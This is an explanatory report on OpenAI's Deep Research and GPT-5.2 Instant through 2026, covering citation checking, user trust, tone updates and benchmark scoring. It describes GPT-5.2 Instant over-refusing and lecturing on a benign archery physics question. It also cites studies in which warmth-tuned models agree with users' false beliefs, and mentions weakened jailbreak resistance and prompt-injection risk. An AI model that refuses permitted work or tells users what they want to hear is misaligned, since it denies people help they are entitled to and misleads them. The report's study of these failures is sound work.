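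It also assumes the report is so long that checking one claim doesn't change the odds for the next. In a real report, the odds of finding an unsupported claim are slightly better. If five of 50 cited claims are unsupported, a reader who checks ten at random has a 69% chance of finding at least one, and a reader who checks 20 has a 93% chance.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the reader recognises every unsupported claim they check. At the 10% error rate, a reader who misses half of them has only a 40% chance of finding at least one unsupported claim in 10 checks, and a 64% chance in 20. Readers are most likely to miss unsupported claims about unfamiliar subjects, and people often commission a report because they don't know the subject.

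Finding no errors in a few claims is therefore weaker evidence of a report's accuracy than it seems. If 10% of a report's claims were unsupported, a reader who checked ten claims would find no errors about a third of the time. At the usual 95% level, ten checks without an error are strong evidence only against error rates above about 26%, and 20 are strong evidence only against rates above about 14%. With a 10% error rate, the reader would have to check 29 claims to have a 95% chance of catching at least one error.

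A random check helps readers judge the report as a whole, but it may miss the claims that a particular decision depends on. The IT manager should check every price and certificate for the product they intend to buy, then sample from the other claims to decide how far to trust the background.

### How often readers check

Most readers do much less than this. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used browsing data from a panel of Google users. On pages with an AI Overview, Google's AI-written answer to a search, people clicked a cited source in 1% of visits. But Google searches are often quick questions with little at stake. Someone who has waited half an hour for a report they need at work has more reason to check it, but also many more citations to get through.

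*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 303 people. Each asked ten questions of their own choice and rated their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. Some participants got answers without citations, and others got answers with one or five. Some of those who saw citations were given random links from other participants' questions.

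People checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.77%), where checking meant only moving the mouse over a citation number, which displayed the web address. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 42% did this at least once. People shown five citations per answer were more likely to do so (59 of 101) than people shown one (24 of 96).

Average trust on a ten-point scale was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations increased trust, but their figures support this only weakly. In their statistical model, citations added 0.39 points and random ones lost 0.27 of that, which leaves a gain of about 0.13 for random citations. The standard error on each estimate is about 0.09, so the true gain could easily be zero. People seem to have sensed that the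 random citations were worse, even though they rarely looked at them.

People also gave lower ratings to the answers whose citations they checked, but they may have checked the answers they already doubted. People who checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot less afterwards.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, had a much larger sample of 4,927 US adults rate AI-written answers to nine search questions. References raised trust by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale, and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.121 points. Both effects were statistically significant but small. Replacing one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one made no detectable difference to trust (a change of −0.021, with a standard error of 0.014). The evidence is weaker for irrelevant links than for broken ones, because irrelevant links appeared in only two of the questions.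 Their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a drop in trust as large as the gain from having references.

Participants who saw references spent about six seconds longer on each answer. They spent the most time on the first answer, so Li and Aral checked whether an invalid link in it lowered participants' trust, and found no evidence that it did.

In these experiments, citations increased trust only modestly, by less than half a point out of ten in one and about a tenth of a point out of seven in the other. The concern for Deep Research users is that bad citations reduce trust in an answer so little, since a reader who rarely opens a source is unlikely to notice that it's the wrong one.

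### Whether a better layout helps

None of these studies tested OpenAI's viewer, and OpenAI published no test of it with the announcement. The closest evidence comes from experiments with other ways of displaying sources.

He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, asked 394 people to question a chatbot about a policy dispute, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, and to write a short essay. Participants saw either no sources or one of four layouts:

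| Layout | Mouse hovers over sources, per person |
|---|---|
| Collapsible list above the answer | 3.8 |
| Card that appears when the mouse is over a citation | 5.2 |
| List below the answer | 26.7 |
| Sidebar with each source next to its citation | 24.0 |

People hovered far more over sources that were always visible, though some of this may have been accidental, since the source cards took up more of the screen. People rarely clicked through to the original page in any layout. The collapsible list had the highest average, 0.85 clicks per person over a conversation of at least four turns, and the hover card had the lowest, 0.32. The cards showed a short extract from the source, and He and Liu suggest that this may have satisfied people who would otherwise have clicked.

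People who used the sidebar also shifted further towards agreeing with the claim under discussion than people who saw no sources. He and Liu tested many combinations of layout and outcome, so this result could be chance. But it suggests that a well-displayed source can persuade people who haven't read it.

*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) compared the same four layouts with 372 people and measured the quality of their work. As the number of citations grew, people with the sidebar scored significantly higher than the others on critical thinking and on combining evidence, according to an automated assessment. This is the most encouraging result for putting sources beside the text. But the participants were under more pressure to use the sources than ChatGPT users are. They first had to watch a video on how to inspect the sources, and they couldn't submit an essay that cited fewer than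 four.

OpenAI's viewer also has its sources on the right, but it may have more in common with the collapsible list. Readers have to expand the column, according to MacRumors, and neither Roth nor OpenAI describes entries that line up with the sentences they support. In Asta, clicking a citation opens a card with an excerpt from the paper, so the reader can compare it with the claim without leaving the report. Haddad and colleagues found that the rate of such clicks rose by 27% between a user's first query and their fourth, which suggests that people can learn to check more when checking is easy.

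Even an interface built for checking may not change what people do with the text. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a system that compares the claims in an AI answer with claims and evidence from the source papers. In a study with 26 researchers, the system significantly lowered their trust in the answers compared with ordinary citations. Yet they edited the AI-written text in much the same way with either display. They valued claim-by-claim checking in principle, but they were short of time, and the system was slow and complicated to use.

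## The GPT-5.2 Instant update of the same day

OpenAI announced the GPT-5.2 Instant update on the same day as the new Deep Research. The two have separate entries in the release notes, and neither mentions the other. Deep Research now ran on GPT-5.2 too, but people who never used Deep Research could still notice the Instant update because Instant wrote most of ChatGPT's ordinary replies.

### Three versions of GPT-5.2

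OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 as Instant, Thinking and Pro. Instant answers without a long reasoning phase. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 for ChatGPT Users a Week After Declaring 'Code Red'* (2025), Thinking is for more complex work, such as coding or summarising long documents, and Pro is for hard questions where a better answer is worth the wait. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says reasoning models learn to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes. Instant therefore has less chance to catch an error before the user reads it.

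Until that day, ChatGPT had automatically sent some free users' questions to a reasoning model. OpenAI ended this on the Free and Go plans and made Instant the default for free users, who could still pick Thinking from a menu. Paid users could choose Instant or let ChatGPT decide when a question needed reasoning. OpenAI was reporting 800 million weekly ChatGPT users at the time, according to the Ars Technica article *OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 after “code red” Google threat alert*. In March 2026 the company called Instant ChatGPT's most-used model, so a small change in the way it responded affected a very large number of conversations.

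### What OpenAI said it had changed

In a two-paragraph announcement on 10 February, OpenAI said users should notice responses "more measured and grounded in tone" and better suited to the conversation. It also promised clearer, more relevant answers to how-to questions and requests for advice, with the most important information more reliably at the start.

The second promise resembled what OpenAI had said in December, when it listed how-to questions among GPT-5.2 Instant's improvements and reported that early testers liked how its explanations put important information first. The February update was apparently meant to make the model do this more consistently. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote of the update: "Not a huge change, but hopefully you find it a little better," as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026).

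The update also applied to the API, which lets developers use OpenAI's models in their own software, where the model was named gpt-5.2-chat-latest. OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-5.2 Chat*, says that this name points to the GPT-5.2 snapshot (a fixed version of the model) used in ChatGPT. The name stayed the same when OpenAI replaced the snapshot. A shop whose customer-service bot used that name would have got the new tone without any change to its code, and any tests it had run in January would have been on an earlier snapshot.

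OpenAI's entry has no scores, before-and-after sample answers, or account of how the company made the change. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December, Aidan Clark, its vice president of research for training, similarly declined to tell Fortune (2025) exactly which training methods had improved the model.

In the December system card, Instant did better than GPT-5.1 Instant on tests about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance on the chatbot, but worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). The card's written conclusions about hallucination concern only Thinking. In April 2026, OpenAI added a section to the card on Thinking's reasoning but added nothing about the February change to Instant.

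The only number reported for the update came from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Aigazine, a minor outlet, reported Altman's announcement that the new version had reached fifth place with a score of 1478, after about 2,300 votes. This was 40 points above an earlier GPT-5.2 version, which the article does not identify. On the usual Elo scale, a model that leads by d points should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes between the two. For 40 points that is about 56%, a modest preference that is consistent with Altman's own description.

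The votes measure what people like, which may have little to do with whether an answer is true. MUFG Americas' *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), which uses data from 8 April, places GPT-5.2's chat version eighth and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 sixteenth. Voters seem to reward an agreeable style as well as ability.

### New instructions or a new model

Less than three weeks earlier, on 22 January, OpenAI had changed Instant's tone in a different way, by editing the system prompt, the written instructions that ChatGPT gives the model before the user's first message. An instruction to be more conversational changes the model's input but not the model itself, and OpenAI can reverse such an edit by restoring the old text.

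A change to the model alters its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds to any text. The effects are harder to predict because the same weights produce the model's tone, facts and refusals. Reversing the change means restoring the old snapshot.

OpenAI's announcement suggests that the February update involved new weights, though OpenAI didn't say so outright. It said the update reached developers using the API, who write their own system prompts and would not normally be affected by an edit to ChatGPT's prompt. The January entry, by contrast, mentions only ChatGPT's default personality.

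Since November 2025, ChatGPT users had been able to choose among eight preset styles, such as Friendly, Efficient and Candid, and on 19 December OpenAI added separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headings and lists. Two people using the same model on 11 February could therefore have had rather different impressions of its tone.

### A year of corrections

OpenAI had been adjusting ChatGPT's manner for most of a year, often in response to complaints about the previous adjustment:

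| Date | Change | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws an update to GPT-4o | Too ready to flatter and agree |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Users call it cold and clinical |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | Warmer and more conversational |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant | Keeps GPT-5.1's warmth |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant, system prompt | More conversational, adapts to context |
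| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant, updated model | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer refusals, caveats and pronouncements |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant, update | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Tighter, with fewer needless emojis |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, update | More natural, with fewer bullet points |

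The GPT-4o episode is the most serious entry because it involved sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when they are wrong. The Ars Technica article reported complaints about the opposite fault in GPT-5.

A different complaint about GPT-5.2 was that its prose was harder to read than that of earlier models. Altman agreed at a meeting with developers on 26 January, saying "I think we just screwed that up," according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026). The article reported that OpenAI had knowingly given up some writing quality for technical gains. The Instant update followed two weeks later, but OpenAI did not present it as a fix for the problem.

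On 13 February, three days after the update, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, GPT-5 Instant and several other models from ChatGPT. People who preferred GPT-4o's manner could no longer switch back to it there and had to use the style settings on a newer model.

OpenAI also replaced GPT-5.2 Instant on 3 March, after the February version had been ChatGPT's current Instant model for three weeks. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI said the old model could refuse questions it should have answered, sound preachy, or come across as "cringe" by making unwarranted assumptions about what users felt. It said the new model would have fewer dead ends and caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing".

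The post includes paired answers from GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI doesn't say whether the GPT-5.2 answers came from before or after the February update, and it chose the examples to show off the new model. The pairs are still the most concrete public evidence of how GPT-5.2 Instant wrote.

In one example, a user asks for help with trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant agrees to help with the physics, but explains at length that it can't help anyone hit a real target, then lists safe alternatives before giving the equations. GPT-5.3 Instant asks for the arrow's speed and a few other details, and calculates that an arrow leaving the bow at 91 metres a second would fly about 845 metres without air resistance. If the older answer came from the February version, OpenAI had not very reliably kept its promise to put important information first.

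Another user asks about the biggest signing of the 2025–26 baseball offseason. GPT-5.2 Instant names Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets in its first sentence, which is the placement the February update was meant to encourage. A reader would have found the answer clear and well organised, but it is wrong because Soto signed in the previous offseason. GPT-5.3 Instant names Kyle Tucker's move to the Los Angeles Dodgers. OpenAI calls GPT-5.2 Instant's answer "staler".

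The third example is about tone, which differs less between the two models than OpenAI's commentary suggests. Asked "why can't i find love in san francisco", GPT-5.2 Instant begins by assuring the user that they are not broken. OpenAI praises GPT-5.3 Instant for leaving this out, but the new model's answer opens with a similar assurance, that the cause is usually not something wrong with the person, and later adds "Not a personal failure". It also describes the user as about to move to New York. The question doesn't mention a move, but ChatGPT can draw on earlier chats, so this may have been true.

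For GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI also published figures on accuracy. On questions from fields such as medicine, law and finance, hallucinations fell by 26.8% with web access and 19.7% without. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, they fell by 22.5% and 9.6%. These are relative reductions, so the largest could mean a drop from 10 errors to about 7. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates or specify the exact models it compared, but it evidently had tests that could have measured how the February update affected accuracy.

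Paying users could keep using GPT-5.2 Instant as a legacy model for three more months. OpenAI planned to retire it on 3 June, but removed all three GPT-5.2 versions from ChatGPT on 12 June and moved existing conversations to the corresponding GPT-5.5 models. On 7 October, OpenAI began replacing the GPT-5.5 models with GPT-6. By then, "Instant" was the lowest setting on a scale of reasoning effort.

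### Whether a warmer tone costs accuracy

Training a model to change its tone can also change the content of its answers, though OpenAI describes tone and accuracy as separate improvements. The main evidence comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who published *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* in *Nature*. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite every reply in a warmer style. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the rewriting instructions, which told GPT-4o to preserve all factual details while acknowledging the user's feelings and writing as if to a trusted friend.

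The researchers then trained five existing models further on the rewritten conversations, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o. Each original model and its warm counterpart answered questions from four tests with clear right answers. The warm models' error rates were higher on all four, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia.

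Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the questions. In their example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, and the warm model sympathises and agrees. The gap between warm and original models depended on what the user had added:

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
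|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than most of these averages.

Standard tests would probably have missed the problem, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and school mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Shorter answers did not explain the errors, since the gap between the warm models and the originals was still 7 points after the researchers adjusted for length.

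Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the examples, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13. This is good evidence that warmth caused the extra errors in the warm versions of those three models. Asking for warmth in a system prompt, as OpenAI did in January, had weaker and less consistent effects, though accuracy fell by up to 14 points in one model when the user stated a false belief.

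Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this explanation. They argue that the training data did the damage, because long, meandering chats are poor preparation for short factual questions. They fine-tuned three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. If warmth were the cause, the original replies should have done little harm. On the three tests that are most directly comparable, they did as much harm as the warm ones:

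| Change in accuracy (points), original replies / warm replies | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| Trivia | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| Medical questions | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |

The average loss across these nine comparisons is 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 with the warm ones.

Both results could be right. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on their three larger models, which had at least 32 billion parameters, while all the models Shi and colleagues fine-tuned had about 8 billion. Shi and colleagues also used nearly ten times as many conversations. Small models may lose more from any fine-tuning, as the general-knowledge result for Llama-8b suggests. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports modest losses on the same general-knowledge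 test in all its models and calls them consistent with the *Nature* paper, but these losses fit the rival explanation at least as well.

Some results in Shi and colleagues' own paper also count against warmth. They built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that matched their tests, which should have removed most of the mismatch. After training on uniformly warm replies, all three models still scored 9 to 23 points lower than before on an honesty test, which measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. In a second version of the set, the tone varied with the task: direct for mathematics, firm against false claims, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Models trained on this version always scored higher on the honesty test than the uniformly warm ones. The test has only 125 questions, so the smaller differences may be noise.

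This second approach seems closest to OpenAI's aim of a tone "more contextually appropriate to the conversation". But it didn't eliminate sycophancy, as Llama resisted agreeing with the user in only 9.6% of cases after the training, up from 3.7% before.

A more sober tone also has risks. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, with an ordinary system prompt and with one that told them to put accuracy first. The second prompt reduced sycophancy in every model, but it made seven of the eight significantly more likely to withhold reassurance that the user's situation warranted. About half of these new failures were severe. A prompt that expressly allowed warmth still had this effect on two of the four models tested with it.

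If warmth itself causes errors, GPT-5.2 Instant's move towards a more measured tone should not have reduced its accuracy, and may have helped most with users who were upset or mistaken. If the training data matter more, the direction of the change in tone is a poor guide to its effect on accuracy, which depends on training examples that OpenAI has not described. Neither study shows how large the effect of this update was, because the researchers used a simple method to make large, deliberate changes to a model's style, whereas OpenAI made what Altman called a small change, probably with a more elaborate method.

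A direct test would have been to ask the January and February versions the same factual questions, with and without a false belief or a sad remark added, and count the errors. Outside researchers would have needed to collect the January answers before 10 February, because after that the public model name referred only to the new version.

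## Deep Research from March to December 2026

OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 Instant in one day, but it kept the old Deep Research available beside the new one for six weeks. The old version, called legacy mode, ended on 26 March, only a week after *ChatGPT Business* (2026) announced the closure on 19 March. Users could still open their existing conversations and reports.

### What testers lost with legacy mode

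Testers have been unable to run the old version since 26 March, so they can no longer measure how much the underlying tool improved in February. They can measure only the effect of the controls, for example by running the same questions with and without a site list.

Old reports are a poor basis for comparing the two versions. Suppose the IT manager asked about password managers in legacy mode in March and repeats the question in December. If the prices differ, the vendors may have changed them, and the newer report probably also comes from a different model. Readers can still check whether a saved report's sources support its claims, as long as the cited pages haven't changed. The best evidence would come from someone who ran the same questions in both versions before 26 March and saved the cited pages along with the reports.

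OpenAI says on its help page that users can choose an older model, which it calls a "legacy model", for a Deep Research task. This is separate from legacy mode. The older model runs inside the current tool, with its plan, site list and viewer, so choosing it doesn't bring back the pre-update version. A tester can put the same question to two models with the same site list to see how much of a difference comes from the model. OpenAI doesn't list the available models on the page.

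### Which model does the research

Deep Research ran on GPT-5.2 in February, and OpenAI removed GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT on 12 June. OpenAI hasn't named a successor on the help page, where it wrote in early June and again in December only that the tool used "the latest models".

By December, that phrase could mean several things. OpenAI began moving ordinary chats to GPT-6 on 7 October, with GPT-6 Sol for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users and GPT-6 Luna for Free and Go. The newer GPT-6.2 models were available in ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks, and Codex, an agent for software development. They were not available in ordinary chats, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*.

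If Deep Research uses the same models as the chats it starts from, a Plus subscriber's report in December comes from GPT-6 Sol and a free user's from GPT-6 Luna. This is a guess, since OpenAI built the first Deep Research on a specially trained version of o3 and may have a separate research model again.

Anyone testing Deep Research should therefore record the date, their subscription plan and any legacy model they selected. Tests run in March and November could have measured different models, and a company that approved the tool after a spring trial may be using something rather different by winter.

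### Connected apps become the default

The site list, the editable plan and the ability to interrupt a run all survived the year. The biggest change was to connected apps. In OpenAI's help page from early June, users chose which apps a run could read. By late November, OpenAI had made eligible apps available automatically:

| | Early June 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Connected apps | The user chooses them | Eligible apps are available automatically |
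| Compatible apps | All apps in ChatGPT | Only apps that support Deep Research |
| Websites | Strict list or priority list | The same, where "Sites" is available |
| Research plan | Editable before the run | The same |
| Sources during a run | The user can change them | The same |

OpenAI doesn't give a date for the change. In its training guide, last updated on 2 September, OpenAI still tells users to add apps "as needed". Either the default changed after that or OpenAI didn't revise the guide to match.

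The new default is better for people who want their own documents in every report. The IT manager no longer has to remember to include SharePoint so that Deep Research can access the company's security requirements.

It's worse for someone who wants to know exactly what a report is based on. For example, the manager might have connected a mailbox months ago to search for old invoices. If they now ask about password managers and enter three vendors' domains with the strict setting, the list limits only the web search, so the run may also be able to read the mailbox. It might find and cite a two-year-old email in which a colleague calls one of the products unreliable. A client who receives the report couldn't open that citation, and might not have expected private email to be among the sources.

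The model doesn't necessarily read every available app, and OpenAI doesn't explain what determines which ones it reads. Users can interrupt a run to remove a source, but by then the tool may already have read it. Disconnecting the app beforehand is safer. It is also more reliable than telling the model in the prompt to ignore email, because the model might not comply.

The default also matters for prompt injection. Keeping private apps out of a run that reads the open web is a sensible precaution. In June this was the default, but by November users with apps connected had to exclude them themselves. The only fixed rule OpenAI offers is Lockdown Mode, which turns Deep Research off altogether.

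In organisations, some of this control has moved from employees to administrators. An employee may be able to search a source that an administrator manages without having connected it personally. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu* (2026) describes settings, introduced on 8 June, that control when ChatGPT must ask before using an app. Administrators can choose "Always ask", but by default ChatGPT can read from connected apps without asking. It asks only before actions that could have important effects outside ChatGPT, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo.

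OpenAI explained a similar change for health data on 14 September by saying that more than 70% of people using ChatGPT's health feature had already chosen to let it use their connected data without asking each time. Many people evidently find repeated requests annoying. But letting ChatGPT use health records in a chat about one's own health is a narrower permission than letting it search a mailbox while it spends half an hour reading unfamiliar websites.

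The other change in the table conflicts more directly with OpenAI's February promise that users could connect Deep Research to "any MCP or app". By November, an app could be available in ChatGPT and still not work with Deep Research. One likely reason is that ChatGPT had added many apps that have little to do with research, such as those for restaurant reservations. In August, OpenAI also ended individual users' synced connections on Enterprise and Edu plans, while it was still working on replacement connections for several services, including Help Scout and Zoho Desk. People who depend on a particular database need to check that Deep Research supports it before planning a project around it.

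### Research in ChatGPT Work

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on 9 July, the same day it publicly released GPT-5.6. ChatGPT Work is meant for longer jobs that end in a finished product, such as a report or a slide deck, and is available on eligible paid plans. Users can follow its progress, answer questions and change its direction, much as they can in Deep Research.

The Decoder's *OpenAI pairs its GPT-5.6 public rollout with ChatGPT Work* reports that users of Work can call on a connected service by typing "@" and its name, or let ChatGPT decide which service is relevant. OpenAI had tried plugins in 2023, but its co-founder Greg Brockman admitted that they "didn't work at all because the models weren't ready". Automatic selection depends on the model judging relevance well. Deep Research's new app default also relies on that judgment, and OpenAI may have changed the default to match Work.

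Other parts of ChatGPT also came to resemble the February design. From August, users could keep a Google document open beside a chat while ChatGPT summarised or analysed it, and in September OpenAI extended this to files in Box, Dropbox and SharePoint, with citations to the original file. On 1 September, OpenAI gave eligible clinicians in the United States nine read-only apps for searching public health sources, including biomedical research and clinical trials. These apps resemble a site list, except that OpenAI has chosen the sources, so clinicians don't need to know in advance where the good evidence is. In November, OpenAI updated how its clinical search finds, evaluates and cites medical evidence, according to its *Note de lansare* (2026), the Romanian edition of its release notes.

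On 9 September, OpenAI announced Deep Research inside Work and Codex. The announcement covered Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu users who had access to Work, on the web, on desktop and on phones. The two versions compare as follows:

| | Deep Research in a chat | In Work and Codex, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A report in the viewer, with downloads | An editable document, presentation, spreadsheet or Site |
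| Site list | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Editable plan | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Redirection during the run | Yes | Yes |
| Usage | Its own allowance | The shared Work and Codex allowance, or credits |

(A Site is a small website that ChatGPT builds and hosts. It has nothing to do with the "Sites" control for limiting a search.)

The shared allowance makes usage harder to predict. In a chat, a counter shows how many research tasks remain, but in Work, a long research run draws on the same allowance as everything else the person does there, including coding in Codex, and the amount it uses varies with the task.

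Users can edit the result without downloading a Word file, but editing can weaken the link between a claim and its source. If the IT manager shortens "certified in 2025" to "certified", the citation stays but may no longer support the sentence. Slides carry a similar risk, since qualifications are usually cut first when a paragraph is reduced to a bullet point. A reader checking the finished slides can't easily tell whether the model or a colleague introduced the error.

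It is unclear whether this version is still available. The announcement was in OpenAI's release notes on 10 September but was gone by 31 October, although the other two entries for that day, on voice and file sharing, were still there. OpenAI didn't explain the removal in the notes or announce a withdrawal in the entries for the weeks between. As of December, its help page for Deep Research doesn't mention Work or Codex, and its page for Work and Codex doesn't mention Deep Research.

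The missing entry could mean that OpenAI withdrew the feature, delayed the rollout or only tidied up the notes. Work can still research a topic and write a report, so a paying user who doesn't find "@Deep Research" there can ask for the research in ordinary words. Work may not follow the same process or read as much, however.

### What Deep Research offers in December 2026

A user can start a run from the message box, the tools menu or the sidebar. The sources a run can read, the user's controls and the report viewer are much the same as in February, apart from the changes to apps.

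OpenAI no longer gives quotas on the help page, saying only that usage varies by plan. The tool isn't available in every country. In organisations, a report now follows the workspace's retention rules, so it may disappear even if nobody deletes the chat. Downloading the report and saving the most important sources would help anyone who may need to defend a decision later.

Users still have to rely on the wording of their prompts for some of the control they want. OpenAI's sample prompts include requests to point out weak or conflicting evidence, or to separate companies' marketing claims from documented evidence. No setting enforces either request, so the user has to rely on the model to follow it, as the polymer researcher did in 2025.

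Coursera's *What Is ChatGPT Deep Research?* says that Google's Gemini Deep Research makes plans and can draw on Google Docs and Sheets, while ChatGPT's tool focuses more on the web and on files the user supplies. This comparison is out of date because ChatGPT's tool now has both of those Gemini features. Someone choosing between the two might do better to run one of their own questions in both and check the citations.

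## How accurate deep research reports have proved in tests

Running the same question in two tools and checking the citations shows which tool did better on that question. A benchmark repeats this for dozens or hundreds of questions and gives each long report a numerical score. Benchmarks calculate these scores in different ways, so a reader who doesn't know the method can easily misread a score of 52% as meaning that half of a report is false.

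### What a grader can measure

Citation support measures whether the cited source supports the claim in the report. Factual accuracy measures whether the claim is true, whatever source it cites. Completeness measures how much of a good answer's content the report includes.

To measure citation support or accuracy, the grader splits the report into claims small enough to check separately. "Vendor A charges $6 a month and has held its certificate since 2021" contains two claims, and one may be right while the other is wrong. The grader checks citation support by looking for the claim on the cited page, and accuracy by looking for good evidence from any source.

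*CogGen* (2026), which presents a system for writing research reports, includes both checks. Human annotators took 148 claims from the densest paragraphs of five reports per system, searched the web for evidence on each, and separately recorded whether the cited sources contained that evidence. The researchers also used a language model to check 11,291 citations, too many for a small team of people. This was an easier task, since the model judged only whether each cited page was relevant to the sentence.

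A report can score well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose the IT manager has two reports on password managers, each with 40 cited claims. The tool wrote the first using only a set list of vendor sites and the second using the open web. A security specialist has a checklist of 20 facts that a good comparison should include.

| | Vendor sites only | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Citation support | 38 of 40 (95%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
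| Factual accuracy | 34 of 40 (85%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Completeness | 9 of 20 (45%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Average of the three | 75% | 75% |

In the first report, six of the 38 supported claims are false because the vendors' pages are out of date. The two unsupported claims are true but have the wrong link, so 34 claims are true in all. The report misses more than half of the checklist, partly because the vendors don't describe their own security failures. The second report is more complete and slightly more accurate, but its citations often lead to pages that don't contain the claim. Both reports have the same average score, so that number alone wouldn't show the manager these differences.

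Real systems can show a wider gap than this between factuality and citation quality. In *DREAM* (2026), the open-source Tongyi Deep Research scored 55.09 for factuality, second among three systems, but only 1.03 for its citations, mainly because it rarely tied a claim to a specific source.

### Checklists and model judges

Measuring a report's completeness requires a list of what a good answer should contain. For *ResearchRubrics* (2025), people wrote and reviewed 2,593 criteria for 101 research requests, or about 26 per request. Some criteria restate what the user asked for, and others cover what a competent researcher would include without being asked.

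The criteria can have different weights. In *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark by the AI search company Perplexity, some weights are negative to penalize errors. A report's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of all positive weights, with anything below zero counted as zero. For example, a report that earns 80 of 100 positive points on a medical task but gives harmful clinical guidance, weighted −50, scores 30. A dangerous recommendation can carry −500, which reduces the score to zero however good the rest of the report is.

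A language model usually applies the criteria, a method called model as judge. It reads the report and one or more criteria, then gives a verdict on whether the report meets each one, with a short reason. Perplexity graded seven systems on 3,934 criteria in five rounds, which required about 138,000 verdicts, far too many for the experts who wrote the criteria to give themselves.

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du and colleagues, 2026) uses two automatic methods to score reports. The first compares the report with a reference report on the same question. If the judge gives the report S points and the reference R, the score is 100 × S / (S + R), so 50 means the judge rated the two equally. The second pairs each cited statement with its web address, fetches the page and has a model decide whether the page supports the statement. Only the second method measures citation support, and testers often leave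 it out.

### The record of the o3-based tool

Perplexity released *DRACO* in February 2026, the month of the update, but tested the previous generation of OpenAI's tool, the June 2025 version of o3 Deep Research that OpenAI offers to developers through the API. The results therefore describe roughly what ChatGPT users had before the update.

Perplexity started with 1,000 difficult requests its users made in September and October 2025. A model removed personal details and made the requests more specific, and the company kept 100, in ten fields. Experts, including medical professionals, lawyers and financial analysts, wrote the grading criteria with a model's help, and other experts reviewed them. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the main judge.

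| Score (%) | OpenAI (o3) | Gemini Deep Research | Perplexity (Claude Opus 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 52.1 | 59.0 | 70.5 |
| Factual accuracy | 51.4 | 54.9 | 67.9 |
| Breadth and depth | 51.4 | 59.9 | 66.0 |
| Presentation | 63.2 | 87.1 | 90.3 |
| Citation quality | 45.8 | 51.5 | 64.6 |
| Medicine | 65.0 | 58.8 | 80.5 |
| Law | 66.7 | 83.5 | 90.2 |
| Finance | 42.1 | 49.4 | 71.0 |

The o3 tool's 51.4% for factual accuracy reflects both accuracy and completeness, so it doesn't mean that half of the tool's claims were false. An average task has 20.5 criteria for accuracy, and 20.1 of them give points for stating a particular fact correctly. A report that omits the fact gets no points, the same as one that gets it wrong. "Citation quality" mostly measures whether a report cites the right primary documents, and a report can do that while misstating what they contain.

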